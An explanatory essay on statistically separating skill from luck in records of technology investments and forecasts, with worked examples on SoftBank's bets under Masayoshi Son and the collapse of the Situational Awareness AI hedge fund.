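# Separating skill from luck in track records of strategic technology bets

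## What skill and luck mean in a record of bets

A track record is the known results of a person's or firm's past bets. A bet is any commitment of money, effort or reputation whose result depends on an uncertain future, such as a public prediction or a decision to build a factory. People use track records to decide whose judgement about technology to trust. In artificial intelligence, some investors, executives and forecasters now have a lot of influence partly because their earlier bets succeeded. But every result depends on both ability and chance, and outsiders see only their combined effect.

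Suppose two investors, Alice and Ben, each publicly predicted in 2006 that touchscreen phones would replace keypad phones within ten years. Both were right. What can a stranger conclude about their judgement?

A stranger can learn very little about Alice's or Ben's skill from one correct call, because the stranger does not know how many other calls of this kind each has made. Suppose that each looked at 100 new technologies over a career. Alice predicted a revolution for 2 of them and was right once. Ben predicted a revolution for 30 and was right three times. Alice's bold calls come true half the time and Ben's one time in ten, but if forecasters like Ben are as common as forecasters like Alice, a hit picked at random is three times as likely to come from someone like Ben.

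In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that an accurate call of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hunch often do. In *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the work by her business school, NYU Stern, Fang warns that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to a series of cranks.

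The effect can occur even when forecasters are well informed. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster who knows everything knowable about a quantity, and an "extremist" who knows just as much but always adds a large constant to the forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. When the researchers scored only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, missing by 1.16 on average compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster. Similarly, anyone who always forecasts a boom will look good to people who check forecasts only after booms.

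### Result = skill + luck

The simplest model of a record is

result = skill + luck.

Skill is the part of performance that would show again if the same person made similar bets. Luck is the part of a result that the bettor neither controlled nor foresaw and that would not repeat. These definitions are close to ordinary usage. According to *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016), a review of how management scholars treat luck, people tend to attribute a result to luck when its cause seems external, unstable and uncontrollable. Instability matters most here because an outsider can check whether results repeat.

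In an invented example of the model, 300 of 900 investors have a skill of +10, meaning that in the long run they earn ten points a year more than the average investor. Another 300 have a skill of 0, and the remaining 300 have a skill of −10. Each year luck adds +10, 0 or −10 to each investor's result, with equal odds and regardless of skill. This gives nine combinations of skill and luck, with about 100 investors in each.

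| Result in year one | Investors | Who they are | Average result in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 100 | high skill, good luck | +10 |
| +10 | 200 | half high skill and neutral luck, half middling skill and good luck | +5 |
| 0 | 300 | an even mix of all three skill levels | 0 |
| −10 | 200 | half low skill and neutral luck, half middling skill and bad luck | −5 |
| −20 | 100 | low skill, bad luck | −10 |

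The top 100 investors are skilled, but their average score halves in year two because their luck that year averages zero. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones because part of the extreme was luck. Nobody in the example became less skilled, and scores across the whole field did not move closer together. About 100 investors again score +20 in year two, but two thirds of them were not in the first year's top group. People who see such a reversal usually look for a cause. Liu and De Rond describe how bosses who praise people after good results and punish them after bad ones can wrongly conclude that praise makes performance worse and punishment improves it.

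How far the leaders fall depends on how much of the spread in results comes from luck, which can be expressed using variance or correlation. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, skill and luck each contribute a variance of about 67, so skill makes up half the total and investors keep half of their lead. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (in step). In the example, the correlation between year-one and year-two results is 0.5.

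Researchers use "persistence" to mean a positive correlation between results in one period and the next, whatever the cause. Skill can cause it, but so can early luck. If lucky early bets make an investor famous, founders may bring that investor their best deals, and the investor can keep doing well with no better judgement than before.

Baseball provides some real values. *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (Albert, 2026) splits batting average, which is hits divided by official turns at bat, into the rate at which a hitter avoids striking out and the rate at which the remaining turns become hits. Among players with at least 300 turns in each of two consecutive seasons between 2004 and 2025, the median year-to-year correlation was 0.86 for strikeout avoidance and 0.44 for both the second rate and batting average as a whole. So a hitter keeps, on average, less than half of his lead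 in batting average from one season to the next, even with at least 300 trials in each season, which is more bets than any technology strategist completes in a lifetime.

### Forecasting, choosing and executing

Batting average is no more repeatable than the noisier of its two components. A technology record has at least three components. Forecasting is predicting what a technology will do. Choosing is picking a good bet, and a sensible size for it, given the forecast. Executing is carrying out the bet by hiring, building, raising money and holding on.

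Suppose that in 2008 Marta foresees that households will soon watch films over the internet instead of on discs. She is right about the technology and about the date. She puts her savings into a company that makes little boxes for connecting televisions to the internet. Television makers then build the same function into their sets, and the company fails. Marta can forecast and cannot choose. Her neighbour Owen expected discs to last. He bought shares in a cable company for the dividend and did very well when all those households paid it for faster connections. A stranger who sees only the two bank balances will go to Owen for advice about technology. (Had Marta instead founded a streaming service and ruined it with bad contracts for film rights, the fault would have lain in execution.)

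Marta's mistake has happened on the scale of whole industries. A forecast that is excellent for one choice can be nearly useless for another. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999) recounts that the United States once had at least 2,000 makes of car, but by the 1990s only three American car companies remained, and none was a splendid investment. Someone who foresaw in 1905 exactly how the car would change the country would still have had little idea which shares to buy. Warren Buffett added that the loser, the horse, was much easier to pick. The country had 21 million horses in 1900 and 5 million in 1998.

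George Gilder, who wrote a technology newsletter, is a more recent case. Gilder's book *Telecosm*, published in September 2000, argued that practically unlimited bandwidth over optical fibre would transform the world. Bandwidth did become cheap and plentiful. Gilder also named nine companies as the "stars" of this future, and Futrelle (2002), in *What happened to tech's biggest fan?*, looked up their share prices nineteen months later. Qualcomm had fallen 34%, Texas Instruments 49%, and the other seven between 85% and 99%. Yet Qualcomm, which Gilder had been praising since 1996, was still more than 800% above its price when Gilder first mentioned it. Whether Gilder appears to have been good at picking companies depends a good deal on which picks one counts and from what date.

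Experiments can separate forecasting from choosing more cleanly by giving people the forecast. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told everyone that the coin would land heads 60% of the time, so the players only had to decide how to bet. Consistently betting 10% to 20% of the money they had on heads would have given them about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum payout of $250. Only 21% of the players reached or came close to the maximum, and 28% went bust. Eighteen of the 61 players bet everything on a single flip.

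Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes a harder version by Haghani's investment firm, in which 118 people with training in finance traded shares and bonds after seeing the front page of the next day's Wall Street Journal with the market prices blacked out. They got the direction right on 51.5% of trades. About half lost money and 16% went bust. Knowing the news was evidently not enough to predict prices reliably, and the size of the players' bets was unrelated to how often they were right. Five veteran traders who played the same game all made money. They were right 63% of the time, passed up about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. Elm Wealth attributes their success mostly to how they sized their bets. That may be right, but the sample is small, the firm invited them because they were already successful, and as professional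 traders they may have remembered some of the days, which all fell between 2008 and 2022.

### Scoring a forecast

Profit reflects all three abilities together. A written forecast isolates one of them if it is precise enough to score. "There is an 80% chance that battery cars will make up more than half of new cars sold in Germany in 2030" is a probability forecast that anyone can check in 2031, whereas "Electric cars are the future" is too vague to score.

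A sensible forecast starts from a base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event happened. Three companies survived from 2,000 early car makes, so the base rate of survival was below 0.2%. This figure is rough because some makes lived on inside larger companies. Anyone who gave a particular car maker even a 10% chance of surviving was claiming to know a great deal.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance will occur. One failed forecast at 80% is very weak evidence of poor calibration, because about one in five such forecasts should fail. Good calibration is also not enough to show skill. If half of the questions in a contest resolve "yes", a person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which questions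 will resolve "yes".

The Brier score penalises both faults. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and a forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so a well-calibrated forecaster who always says 80% averages

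0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Exaggeration also worsens the expected score, because a person who believes 80% but announces 100% can expect 0.20 instead of 0.16. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, meaning that forecasters can't expect to improve their score by stating a probability they don't believe. Two versions of the score are in use. The original counts the gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. The Good Judgment Project, which won a large forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, used the doubled version (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). On that scale, the 0.16 above becomes 0.32 and a constant 50% scores 0.5.

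### Why strategic technology bets are hard to read

Forecasters in that tournament faced hundreds of questions, most of which resolved within a year. A chief executive may make three or four very large technology bets in a career and wait a decade for the result of each. People who discussed the coin game with Haghani and Dewey immediately noticed this difference in pace. The game offered 300 flips in 30 minutes, while an investor in shares waits 30 years for the equivalent of 30 flips. When a bet takes years to play out, whether it looks right can also depend on the date chosen to judge it, as it did with Gilder and Qualcomm.

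Gilder's nine stars fell together when the telecoms boom ended, so they were not nine separate tests either. Bets whose outcomes share one cause provide much less information than the same number of independent bets.

Technology returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total, so equally skilled people can end up with very unequal fortunes. The coin game shows this if the cap on winnings is removed. Suppose equally skilled players start with $25 and each bet 20% of their current money on heads, 300 times. The average final fortune is about $3.2 million, but the median player, with 180 heads, ends with $10,504. Each head in place of a tail multiplies the final sum by 1.5, so a player with 188 heads has about $269,000 and one with 172 has about $410. Roughly a third of players would land outside that range. Ranking the players by wealth would make a few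 of them look exceptionally skilled, when they were only luckier.

Finally, nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had bet differently. If it spends ten billion dollars on data centres and prospers, its accounts do not show how it would have done without them, with half as many, or if it had built them two years later. Historians and analysts can argue about such counterfactuals, which Liu and De Rond list as one of the main ways scholars think about luck, but no later result will settle the argument. In practice, people judge executives by the outcome and treat them as heroes or villains even when their decisions were identical.

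## How much a handful of results can show

The results of an executive's four big bets give outsiders some evidence about her skill. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula in 1910 that can show how much. It calculates how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions, and the same algebra works for bets.

### From one result to an average

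This section uses the same model, in which a result is the sum of skill and luck. We scale single results so that their variance across people is 1. Skill accounts for a share r of that variance, and luck accounts for the remaining 1 − r.

Now let each person make n independent bets and report the average. A person's skill is the same in every bet, so averaging leaves its variance at r. Luck changes from bet to bet and partly cancels out, which cuts its variance to (1 − r)/n. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's measured results that comes from lasting differences between them, so

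reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If skill explains 5% of the variance in one result, five bets have a reliability of 0.25/1.20, or 0.21. Nearly four fifths of the variance in people's five-bet averages is still luck. Solving the formula for n gives the number of bets needed for a chosen reliability R:

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

For a reliability of 0.8 this comes to 0.76/0.01 = 76 bets.

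The 5% is an assumption and may be too high. In baseball, the year-to-year correlation of 0.44 in batting average implies that skill accounts for at most about 0.3% of the variance in a single turn at bat. Skill may well matter more in each business bet, since a turn at bat takes minutes and a company can study a technology for a year before it commits money, although its competitors can do the same.

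### Pulling the estimate towards the group

Suppose that bets in some field return 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 100 percentage points. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the average.) Nadia's first five bets returned 50% on average. The best guess at her skill lies between her own record and the group's:

estimate = group average + reliability × (own average − group average).

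With r = 0.05 this is 10 + 0.21 × 40, or about 18%. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage. The multiplier is the reliability, which is the skill variance divided by the total variance of the averages. Because luck is unrelated to skill, when one person's average is a point higher than another's, the expected difference in their skill is that fraction of a point.

| Number of bets | Reliability | Estimate of Nadia's skill if her bets average 50% |
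|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 24% |
| 19 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 76 | 0.80 | 42% |
| 171 | 0.90 | 46% |

The estimate of 18% is also very uncertain. Before Nadia made any bets, a stranger would have put her skill at 10%, give or take 22 points. After five bets, the estimate is 18%, give or take 20 points.

Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Nadia's colleague Tom has made 40 bets, which returned 30% on average. His record has a reliability of 0.68, so the estimate for him is about 24%, well above Nadia's 18%. Anyone who ranks investors by raw averages will tend to find people with short records at both the top and the bottom.

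The formula needs a group average and a value of r, and the group's own results can often supply both, an approach called empirical Bayes. If 200 investors make five bets each, the variance among each investor's own bets shows how much results vary when skill stays the same. If that variance is 9,500, luck alone should give the five-bet averages a variance of 9,500/5 = 1,900. If the averages have a variance of 2,400, the extra 500 is the estimate of skill variance, and the reliability is 500/2,400, or 0.21.

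Even 200 investors are too few to show how much skill varies. If results follow a bell curve, the standard error of that estimate of 500 is about 260, so the data are compatible with a true value near zero, meaning almost no differences in skill, and with one twice the estimate. There is no group of 200 chief executives making ten-billion-dollar bets.

### Three successes in ten

Many records are only lists of hits and misses. Suppose that a skilled picker of technologies succeeds 20% of the time and an unskilled one 10%, and that someone has had three successes in ten independent bets. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this record is if the picker is skilled than if the picker is unskilled. A success is twice as probable under skill (20% against 10%) and a failure is eight ninths as probable (80% against 90%). The ratio for the whole record is therefore

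2³ × (8/9)⁷ ≈ 3.5.

About six failures cancel one success.

To turn this into a probability of skill, we need a prior, which is the probability of skill a stranger would have given before seeing the record. If one picker in ten is skilled, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 3.5 to 9, or about a 28% chance that the picker is skilled, even though they succeeded at three times the unskilled rate.

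This person's next bet has a 12.8% chance of succeeding, given a 28% chance that their success rate is 20% and a 72% chance that it is 10%. The shrinkage formula gives nearly the same answer, 12.6%. Ten results barely move the estimate from the group average of 11% because, in a group with one skilled picker in ten, skill explains only about 0.9% of the variance in a single hit or miss.

### Seventy bets to tell two pickers apart

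How long would the record have to be? The standard calculation fixes two error rates in advance. An unskilled picker should pass the test by luck no more than 5% of the time, and a skilled picker should pass at least 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. An engineering handbook page, NIST's *Sample sizes required*, has the formula, along with a factory example that uses the same numbers: a manager whose product line runs at 10% defective wants to notice a rise to 20%. For the two pickers it gives

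N = ((1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / 0.1)² ≈ 69.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the two error rates. The bell curve only approximates success counts, which are whole numbers, so the handbook recommends a correction that raises the answer to 79. The factory manager, who accepts only a 10% risk of missing the change, needs 102 items, or 112 with the correction.

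An investor who makes four bets a year would need more than 17 years to make 69, plus the wait for the last results. That number also assumes that skill doubles the success rate, which is a very large effect. If skill raises the rate only from 10% to 15%, the same formula gives about 250 bets.

Passing such a test does not by itself mean that someone is probably skilled, because that also depends on how rare skill is. If 100 of 1,000 pickers were skilled, 80 of the skilled pickers would pass, along with 45 of the 900 unskilled ones, so more than a third of those who passed would be unskilled. If only 10 of the 1,000 were skilled, about 86% of those who passed would be unskilled.

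Researchers who work with real records ask for similar amounts of data. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) estimates that an investor would need to see 25 or more past funds to identify the best venture capital firms with reasonable certainty, and each fund holds many bets. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project picked its best forecasters after seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions each.

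### Where the prior comes from

With only ten bets, the probability of skill depends heavily on the prior. The table shows this probability for the same two kinds of picker after three successes in ten bets and after fifteen in fifty.

| Share of skilled pickers in the group | After 3 successes in 10 | After 15 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 84% |
| 10% | 28% | 98% |
| 30% | 60% | more than 99% |
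| 50% | 78% | more than 99% |

Two honest people with different priors can look at the same ten results and put the probability of skill at 3% and 78%. Fifty results would bring their estimates close together, but people rarely get that many in technology strategy. It therefore helps to report the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply it to their own priors.

A defensible prior starts from a reference group of people who made the same kind of bet at about the same time, chosen without regard to how their bets turned out. For a venture investor, this might be everyone who became a partner at a venture firm in the same five years, including those who left the business. A prior based on a list of famous investors would count the same wins twice, because fame already reflects success.

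A comparison group of all venture investors provides plenty of data, but most of them have little in common with someone who puts $30 billion into one company. A group limited to people who have put that much into one private company would be a much closer match but would have almost no members. It is reasonable to start with the larger group and narrow it only by traits that have been associated with better results across many people. A physics degree might be such a trait, but a reputation for boldness probably isn't, since Denrell and Fang's work on extreme forecasts suggests that people who make bold forecasts often have worse judgment.

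Sorting people into two types is also a simplification. Some pickers may succeed less often than the 10% assumed for unskilled pickers, perhaps because they pay too much for whatever is fashionable. Adding a third type with a 5% success rate would make long runs of failure more informative, although three hits in ten would be strong evidence that a picker was not of that type.

### When one win makes up the record

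So far, every success has counted equally, regardless of its return. But technology returns are heavy-tailed, so the size of a success matters too. Korteweg and Sørensen describe venture capital returns as "highly skewed" and built their statistical model to avoid assuming a bell curve.

When returns come mostly from rare, large wins, the average of a few bets can be far from the long-run average. As an extreme case, suppose every bet has a 1% chance of returning 200 times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. In the long run, each dollar bet returns two dollars. If 1,000 equally able people make ten equal bets each, about 904 of them lose everything. About 91 have one win and average 20 times their money, and about four have more than one win, so nobody's record is close to the true average of 2.

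Suppose some people have a 2% chance of winning each bet, twice that of the others. About 817 in 1,000 of them also lose all ten bets. One win in ten is only 1.8 times as probable for them as for the others, so it raises a prior probability of 10% that someone is in the better group to about 17%. The win is weak evidence of skill, even though it accounts for all the money in the record. If the two groups are the same size, skill explains less than 0.2% of the variance in a single return, and a person's average return would need to cover roughly 2,400 bets to reach a reliability of 0.8.

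Counting successes is steadier, but it leaves out how large each one was. Suppose two investors each made ten bets of $1 million. Three of Rosa's bets returned $3 million each and the rest returned nothing. One of Viktor's returned $45 million, one returned $3 million, two returned $1 million each and six returned nothing.

| Measure | Rosa | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Total returned on $10 million | $9 million | $50 million |
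| Bets that at least tripled | 3 | 2 |
| Median return per dollar | $0 | $0 |
| Return per dollar without the best bet | $0.67 | $0.56 |

Rosa is the better investor by number of successes, but she lost money overall. Viktor is far ahead on the total because of one company. They tie on the median because most of the bets in both records failed. Without their best bets, both lost money, Viktor slightly more.

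A better method uses the size of each win but asks how much more often skilled people have wins of that size. The Pareto distribution is a common model for such sizes. In this model the chance that a successful bet returns more than x times the stake is x^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Suppose α is 1.2 for skilled investors and 1.5 for the rest, so that the average success returns 6 times the stake for the first group and 3 times for the second. The likelihood ratio for a single success that returns x times the stake is then

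(1.2/1.5) × x^(1.5 − 1.2) = 0.8 × x^0.3.

A success that only returns the stake has a ratio of 0.8 and so counts slightly against skill, while one that doubles the money is neutral. A hundredfold return gives a ratio of about 3.2 and a thousandfold return about 6.4, so under these assumptions a return ten times larger only doubles the ratio. The figures depend on the two values of α, which are very hard to estimate because the largest wins are rare.

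### SoftBank's record under Masayoshi Son

Masayoshi Son founded and runs SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Four of its bets often come up in arguments about his judgement. In 2000 SoftBank put $20 million into Alibaba, a Chinese online marketplace, and the stake was worth more than $50 billion when Alibaba listed in New York in 2014. SoftBank later put more than $10 billion into WeWork, an office-rental company that filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Its first Vision Fund, which invests in technology companies, built up a stake of about $4 billion in the chip designer Nvidia and sold it in 2019. Most recently, SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for about 13% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

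Alibaba is clearly a success and WeWork a failure, but Nvidia is harder to label. Son's fund chose a company that later became the most valuable in the world, then sold its stake before the AI boom. SoftBank afterwards bought Nvidia shares again, as the finance site Parameter notes. It sold those in October 2025 for $5.83 billion, some of it meant for OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). In the terms used earlier, the forecast and the choice of company were good, but the execution failed because SoftBank did not keep its shares. A record of profits and losses does not show this failure because it leaves out the gains SoftBank missed.

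Son's bet on OpenAI has no final result yet. Depending on how one labels it and Nvidia, he has between one and three successes in four bets. With the 10% and 20% success rates used above and a prior of 10%, the probability that he is a skilled picker ranges from 14% to 44%. Even that range makes the method look more reliable than it is, because SoftBank's funds have invested in hundreds of companies, and people talk about these four bets because they were so large or turned out so dramatically.

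The funds' combined results are more informative. *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO* (Clavel, 2026) reports that by the end of March 2026 the funds had invested $191.6 billion, which had become $236.9 billion, counting both money already returned and the estimated value of their remaining holdings. That is a gain of about $45 billion, or 24%, before taxes and expenses. If the average dollar was invested for five years, it earned a little over 4% a year.

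Nearly all of the gain came from one company. At the same date, SoftBank's OpenAI stake had cost $34.6 billion and was worth $79.6 billion, a gain of $45.0 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The funds' other investments had cost about $157 billion and gained about $0.3 billion. The second Vision Fund recorded a slightly smaller OpenAI gain for the year, $42.1 billion, which would put the gain on the other investments at about $3 billion. That fund had gained $21.8 billion since it began, but without OpenAI it would have lost more than $20 billion.

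Yet OpenAI may not be Son's best bet. SoftBank bought Arm, a British chip designer, in 2016 and holds most of its stake outside the Vision Funds. In late June 2026 SoftBank's assets minus its debts came to ¥74 trillion, and its Arm shares were worth ¥55 trillion, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Measured by return on each dollar, Alibaba is far ahead of both. Anyone who removes the best bet from the record first has to specify whether "best" means the most money or the highest multiple, and which of SoftBank's holdings to count.

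Removing the OpenAI holding is a fair way to check how fragile the record is. It shows that, for the Vision Funds, a claim such as Clavel's that the capital now flooding into AI "only vindicates our approach" rests on a single holding whose value nobody has yet tested by selling all of it. SoftBank has also helped to set that value. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. When an investor buys more of a company at a higher price, the shares it already owns go up in value on paper.

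Removing an investor's best bet is an unfair way to measure skill. An investor in heavy-tailed bets expects most of them to disappoint and looks for one that will pay for the rest, so almost every good record of this kind looks poor without its best bet. In the example with 200-fold payoffs, removing the best bet leaves nearly everyone with nothing, skilled or not. Removing the worst bet as well doesn't correct for this, because a bet can gain far more than its stake, which is the most it can lose. Son also chose to put 18% of the funds' money into OpenAI, and deciding how much to bet is part of choosing well. A fair test would remove the best bet from every investor in a reference group and compare what is left, but hardly any investors have made bets this large.

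Using likelihood ratios avoids having to choose between keeping a bet and deleting it. With the invented Pareto figures, a thousandfold return multiplies the odds of skill by about 6.4, and Alibaba returned more than that. Eight successes that only returned SoftBank's money would cancel such a win. OpenAI supplied nearly all of the Vision Funds' profit, but it had returned 2.3 times its cost by March 2026, which barely changes the odds. This seems about right, because SoftBank made its large investments in OpenAI from 2025 on, when ChatGPT was already famous and many investors would have bought the same shares if they had had the money. The investment in Alibaba took more foresight, but it is a single result from 26 years ago.

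The verdict on Son's skill also depends on the date it is made, because SoftBank's value changed far more over eight months of 2026 than his skill can have. The company's assets minus debts were worth ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March and ¥72.3 trillion at the end of June, then fell to ¥58.3 trillion by its later estimate, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). IANS's *SoftBank reports $7.1 billion quarterly loss as AI investment concerns weigh* (2026) reported that by 10 November the share price had dropped more than 50% from its June record. On 20 November it fell by as much as 16.6% in a day.

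OpenAI's value may meanwhile be rising. A Chinese account of a Reuters report, 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), gives a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI's latest funding round. At that price, a 13% stake would be worth about $160 billion, two and a half times what SoftBank paid. The same report puts SoftBank's borrowing against its Arm shares at about $25 billion. A slump in AI shares would reduce the value of Arm and OpenAI together without reducing that debt.

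## Bets that win and lose together

When a record contains bets as closely linked as SoftBank's on Arm and OpenAI, an outsider has to work out how many independent bets the record is equivalent to.

### Why twenty bets can be worth two

Suppose an investor makes n bets of equal size. The luck in each has variance σ², and the luck in any two has correlation ρ. When she adds up the results, each bet contributes its own variance of σ². Each also moves with the n − 1 others, which adds ρσ² every time. The total is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives

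variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

An average of m independent bets would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of bets, which is the number of independent bets that would carry as much information as the correlated ones she made:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty bets with a correlation ρ of 0.5 count as only 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent bets. Adding more bets never raises this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here, because extra bets average out the luck specific to each company but not the luck that all the companies share.

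| Correlation | 5 bets | 20 bets | 100 bets | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If skill explains 5% of the variance in a single bet, as it did for Nadia, the average of 20 independent bets has a reliability of 0.51. If the bets have a correlation of 0.5, the reliability falls to 0.09.

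Unequal stakes lower the number further. The formula accounts for them if n is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the portfolio, instead of the number of holdings. For an investor with half her money in one company and the rest spread evenly over ten others, n is 3.6 instead of 11.

Correlations also tend to rise in a crisis. The finance blog Streetwise Professor describes how this happens to large funds that invest borrowed money. Losses force these funds to sell shares to satisfy their lenders, the sales push prices down, and trades that had seemed unrelated start losing money together. If the correlation among 20 bets jumps from 0.3 to 0.8, their effective number falls from 3.0 to 1.2.

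### Separating the boom from the picks

A single cause that moves many bets at once, such as a boom in AI shares, is a common factor. Analysts try to remove it with a regression, which fits a straight line to pairs of monthly returns, one from the fund and one from a market or sector index:

fund return = alpha + beta × index return + remainder.

Both returns are in excess of the interest on cash. Beta is the slope of the line, or how many points the fund moves when the index moves by one. Alpha is the average return that the index does not account for, and investors use it as a measure of how well a manager selects. (It has nothing to do with the α in the Pareto formula.)

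Suppose Priya runs a fund of chip shares with a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of 4% a year. In a year when the chip index beats cash by 40 points, she can expect to beat cash by 4 + 1.5 × 40 = 64 points, only 4 of which come from her selection.

Now suppose she uses leverage, borrowing three dollars for each dollar of her own to buy more of the same shares. Her alpha becomes 16% and her beta 6, so she earns 256 points in the same year if the lender charges no more than the cash rate. She looks like a far better investor, but her picks still supply one sixteenth of the return. A 17% fall in the index would wipe out her capital.

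Leverage does not change the information ratio, which is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the part of returns that the index does not explain. If that standard deviation is 8 points a year for Priya without borrowing, her ratio is 4/8 = 0.5. Borrowing multiplies both numbers by four, so her ratio is 16/32, which is still 0.5.

The ratio also determines how long it takes to show that alpha is above zero. After T years, the standard error of Priya's average alpha is 8/√T. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, so

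t = information ratio × √T.

Researchers commonly ask for a t-statistic of about 2. A manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching that after 16 years, and an 80% chance after about 32. Measuring returns daily instead of monthly gives a precise estimate of beta much sooner but barely improves the estimate of alpha, because the precision of an average return depends on how many years the record covers.

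### When choosing the boom is the skill

Whether an investor's choice of sector counts toward her alpha depends on the index used for comparison. Suppose she moved all her money into an ordinary chip fund just before a chip boom and kept it there. Her alpha is zero when measured against a chip index but large when measured against the whole share market. The chip index is right for judging how well she picks chip companies, and the broad index is right for judging her decision to own them at all.

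That decision can take skill in both forecasting and choosing. It is better evidence of skill if she explained her reasons in advance, while most investors disagreed and prices were low. But it is still one decision, and all the shares in the fund test that same decision. If skilled pickers succeed 20% of the time and unskilled pickers 10%, as in the last section, one success doubles the odds of skill and raises its probability from 10% to 18%. Counting 20 rising AI shares as 20 separate successes would multiply the odds by about a million.

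Bets on the same theme count as only roughly one bet because the theme can face new tests. An investor who holds on through a slump that scares off most others has made another decision, though it is closely related to the first. To show a lasting ability to spot booms, she would have to spot several.

### The rise and fall of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay in June 2024 arguing that AI would advance much sooner than most people expected. A month later he launched a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund that can borrow and bet against shares, and named it Situational Awareness after the essay. He had never managed money before, Son (2026) reported for CNBC in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. He started with about $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments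 company Stripe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*.

The fund invested in companies that supply AI developers. CoreWeave and Nebius rent out computing power, SK Hynix and SanDisk make memory chips, Bloom Energy makes fuel cells, and several bitcoin miners were turning their sites into AI data centres. The fund also sold software companies short, which means borrowing their shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. According to The Free Press, these companies included Salesforce and Intuit, and the fund shorted them because it expected AI models to soon make much of their software unnecessary.

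All the fund's purchases depended on technology companies continuing to spend more on computing, as 胡 (2026) pointed out in *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金* for Tencent News, even though the fund looked diversified because it held chips, cloud computing and electricity. The short positions did not offset this risk. Both bets "pointed the same way", according to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026). Shorting one technology share while holding another protects an investor when both fall, but Aschenbrenner was betting on the gap between hardware and software, so he needed one to rise and the other to fall.

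This paid extremely well for more than a year. The blog post *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists gains of 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025. The fund gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026. Aschenbrenner reported that figure to investors on 24 July, when AI shares were already falling, and suggested that it was a good time to add money.

Over two weeks in July, most of the fund's AI shares fell by more than 30%, while shares in the software companies it had shorted rose by a similar amount, according to The Free Press. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were betting against those shares because they expected it to have to sell. Its lenders, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America, made margin calls, demanding more collateral because the assets behind their loans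 had lost value. The fund could not meet them, and on 30 July it sold its public shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm. It kept its private holdings, including a stake of about $5 billion in the AI developer Anthropic.

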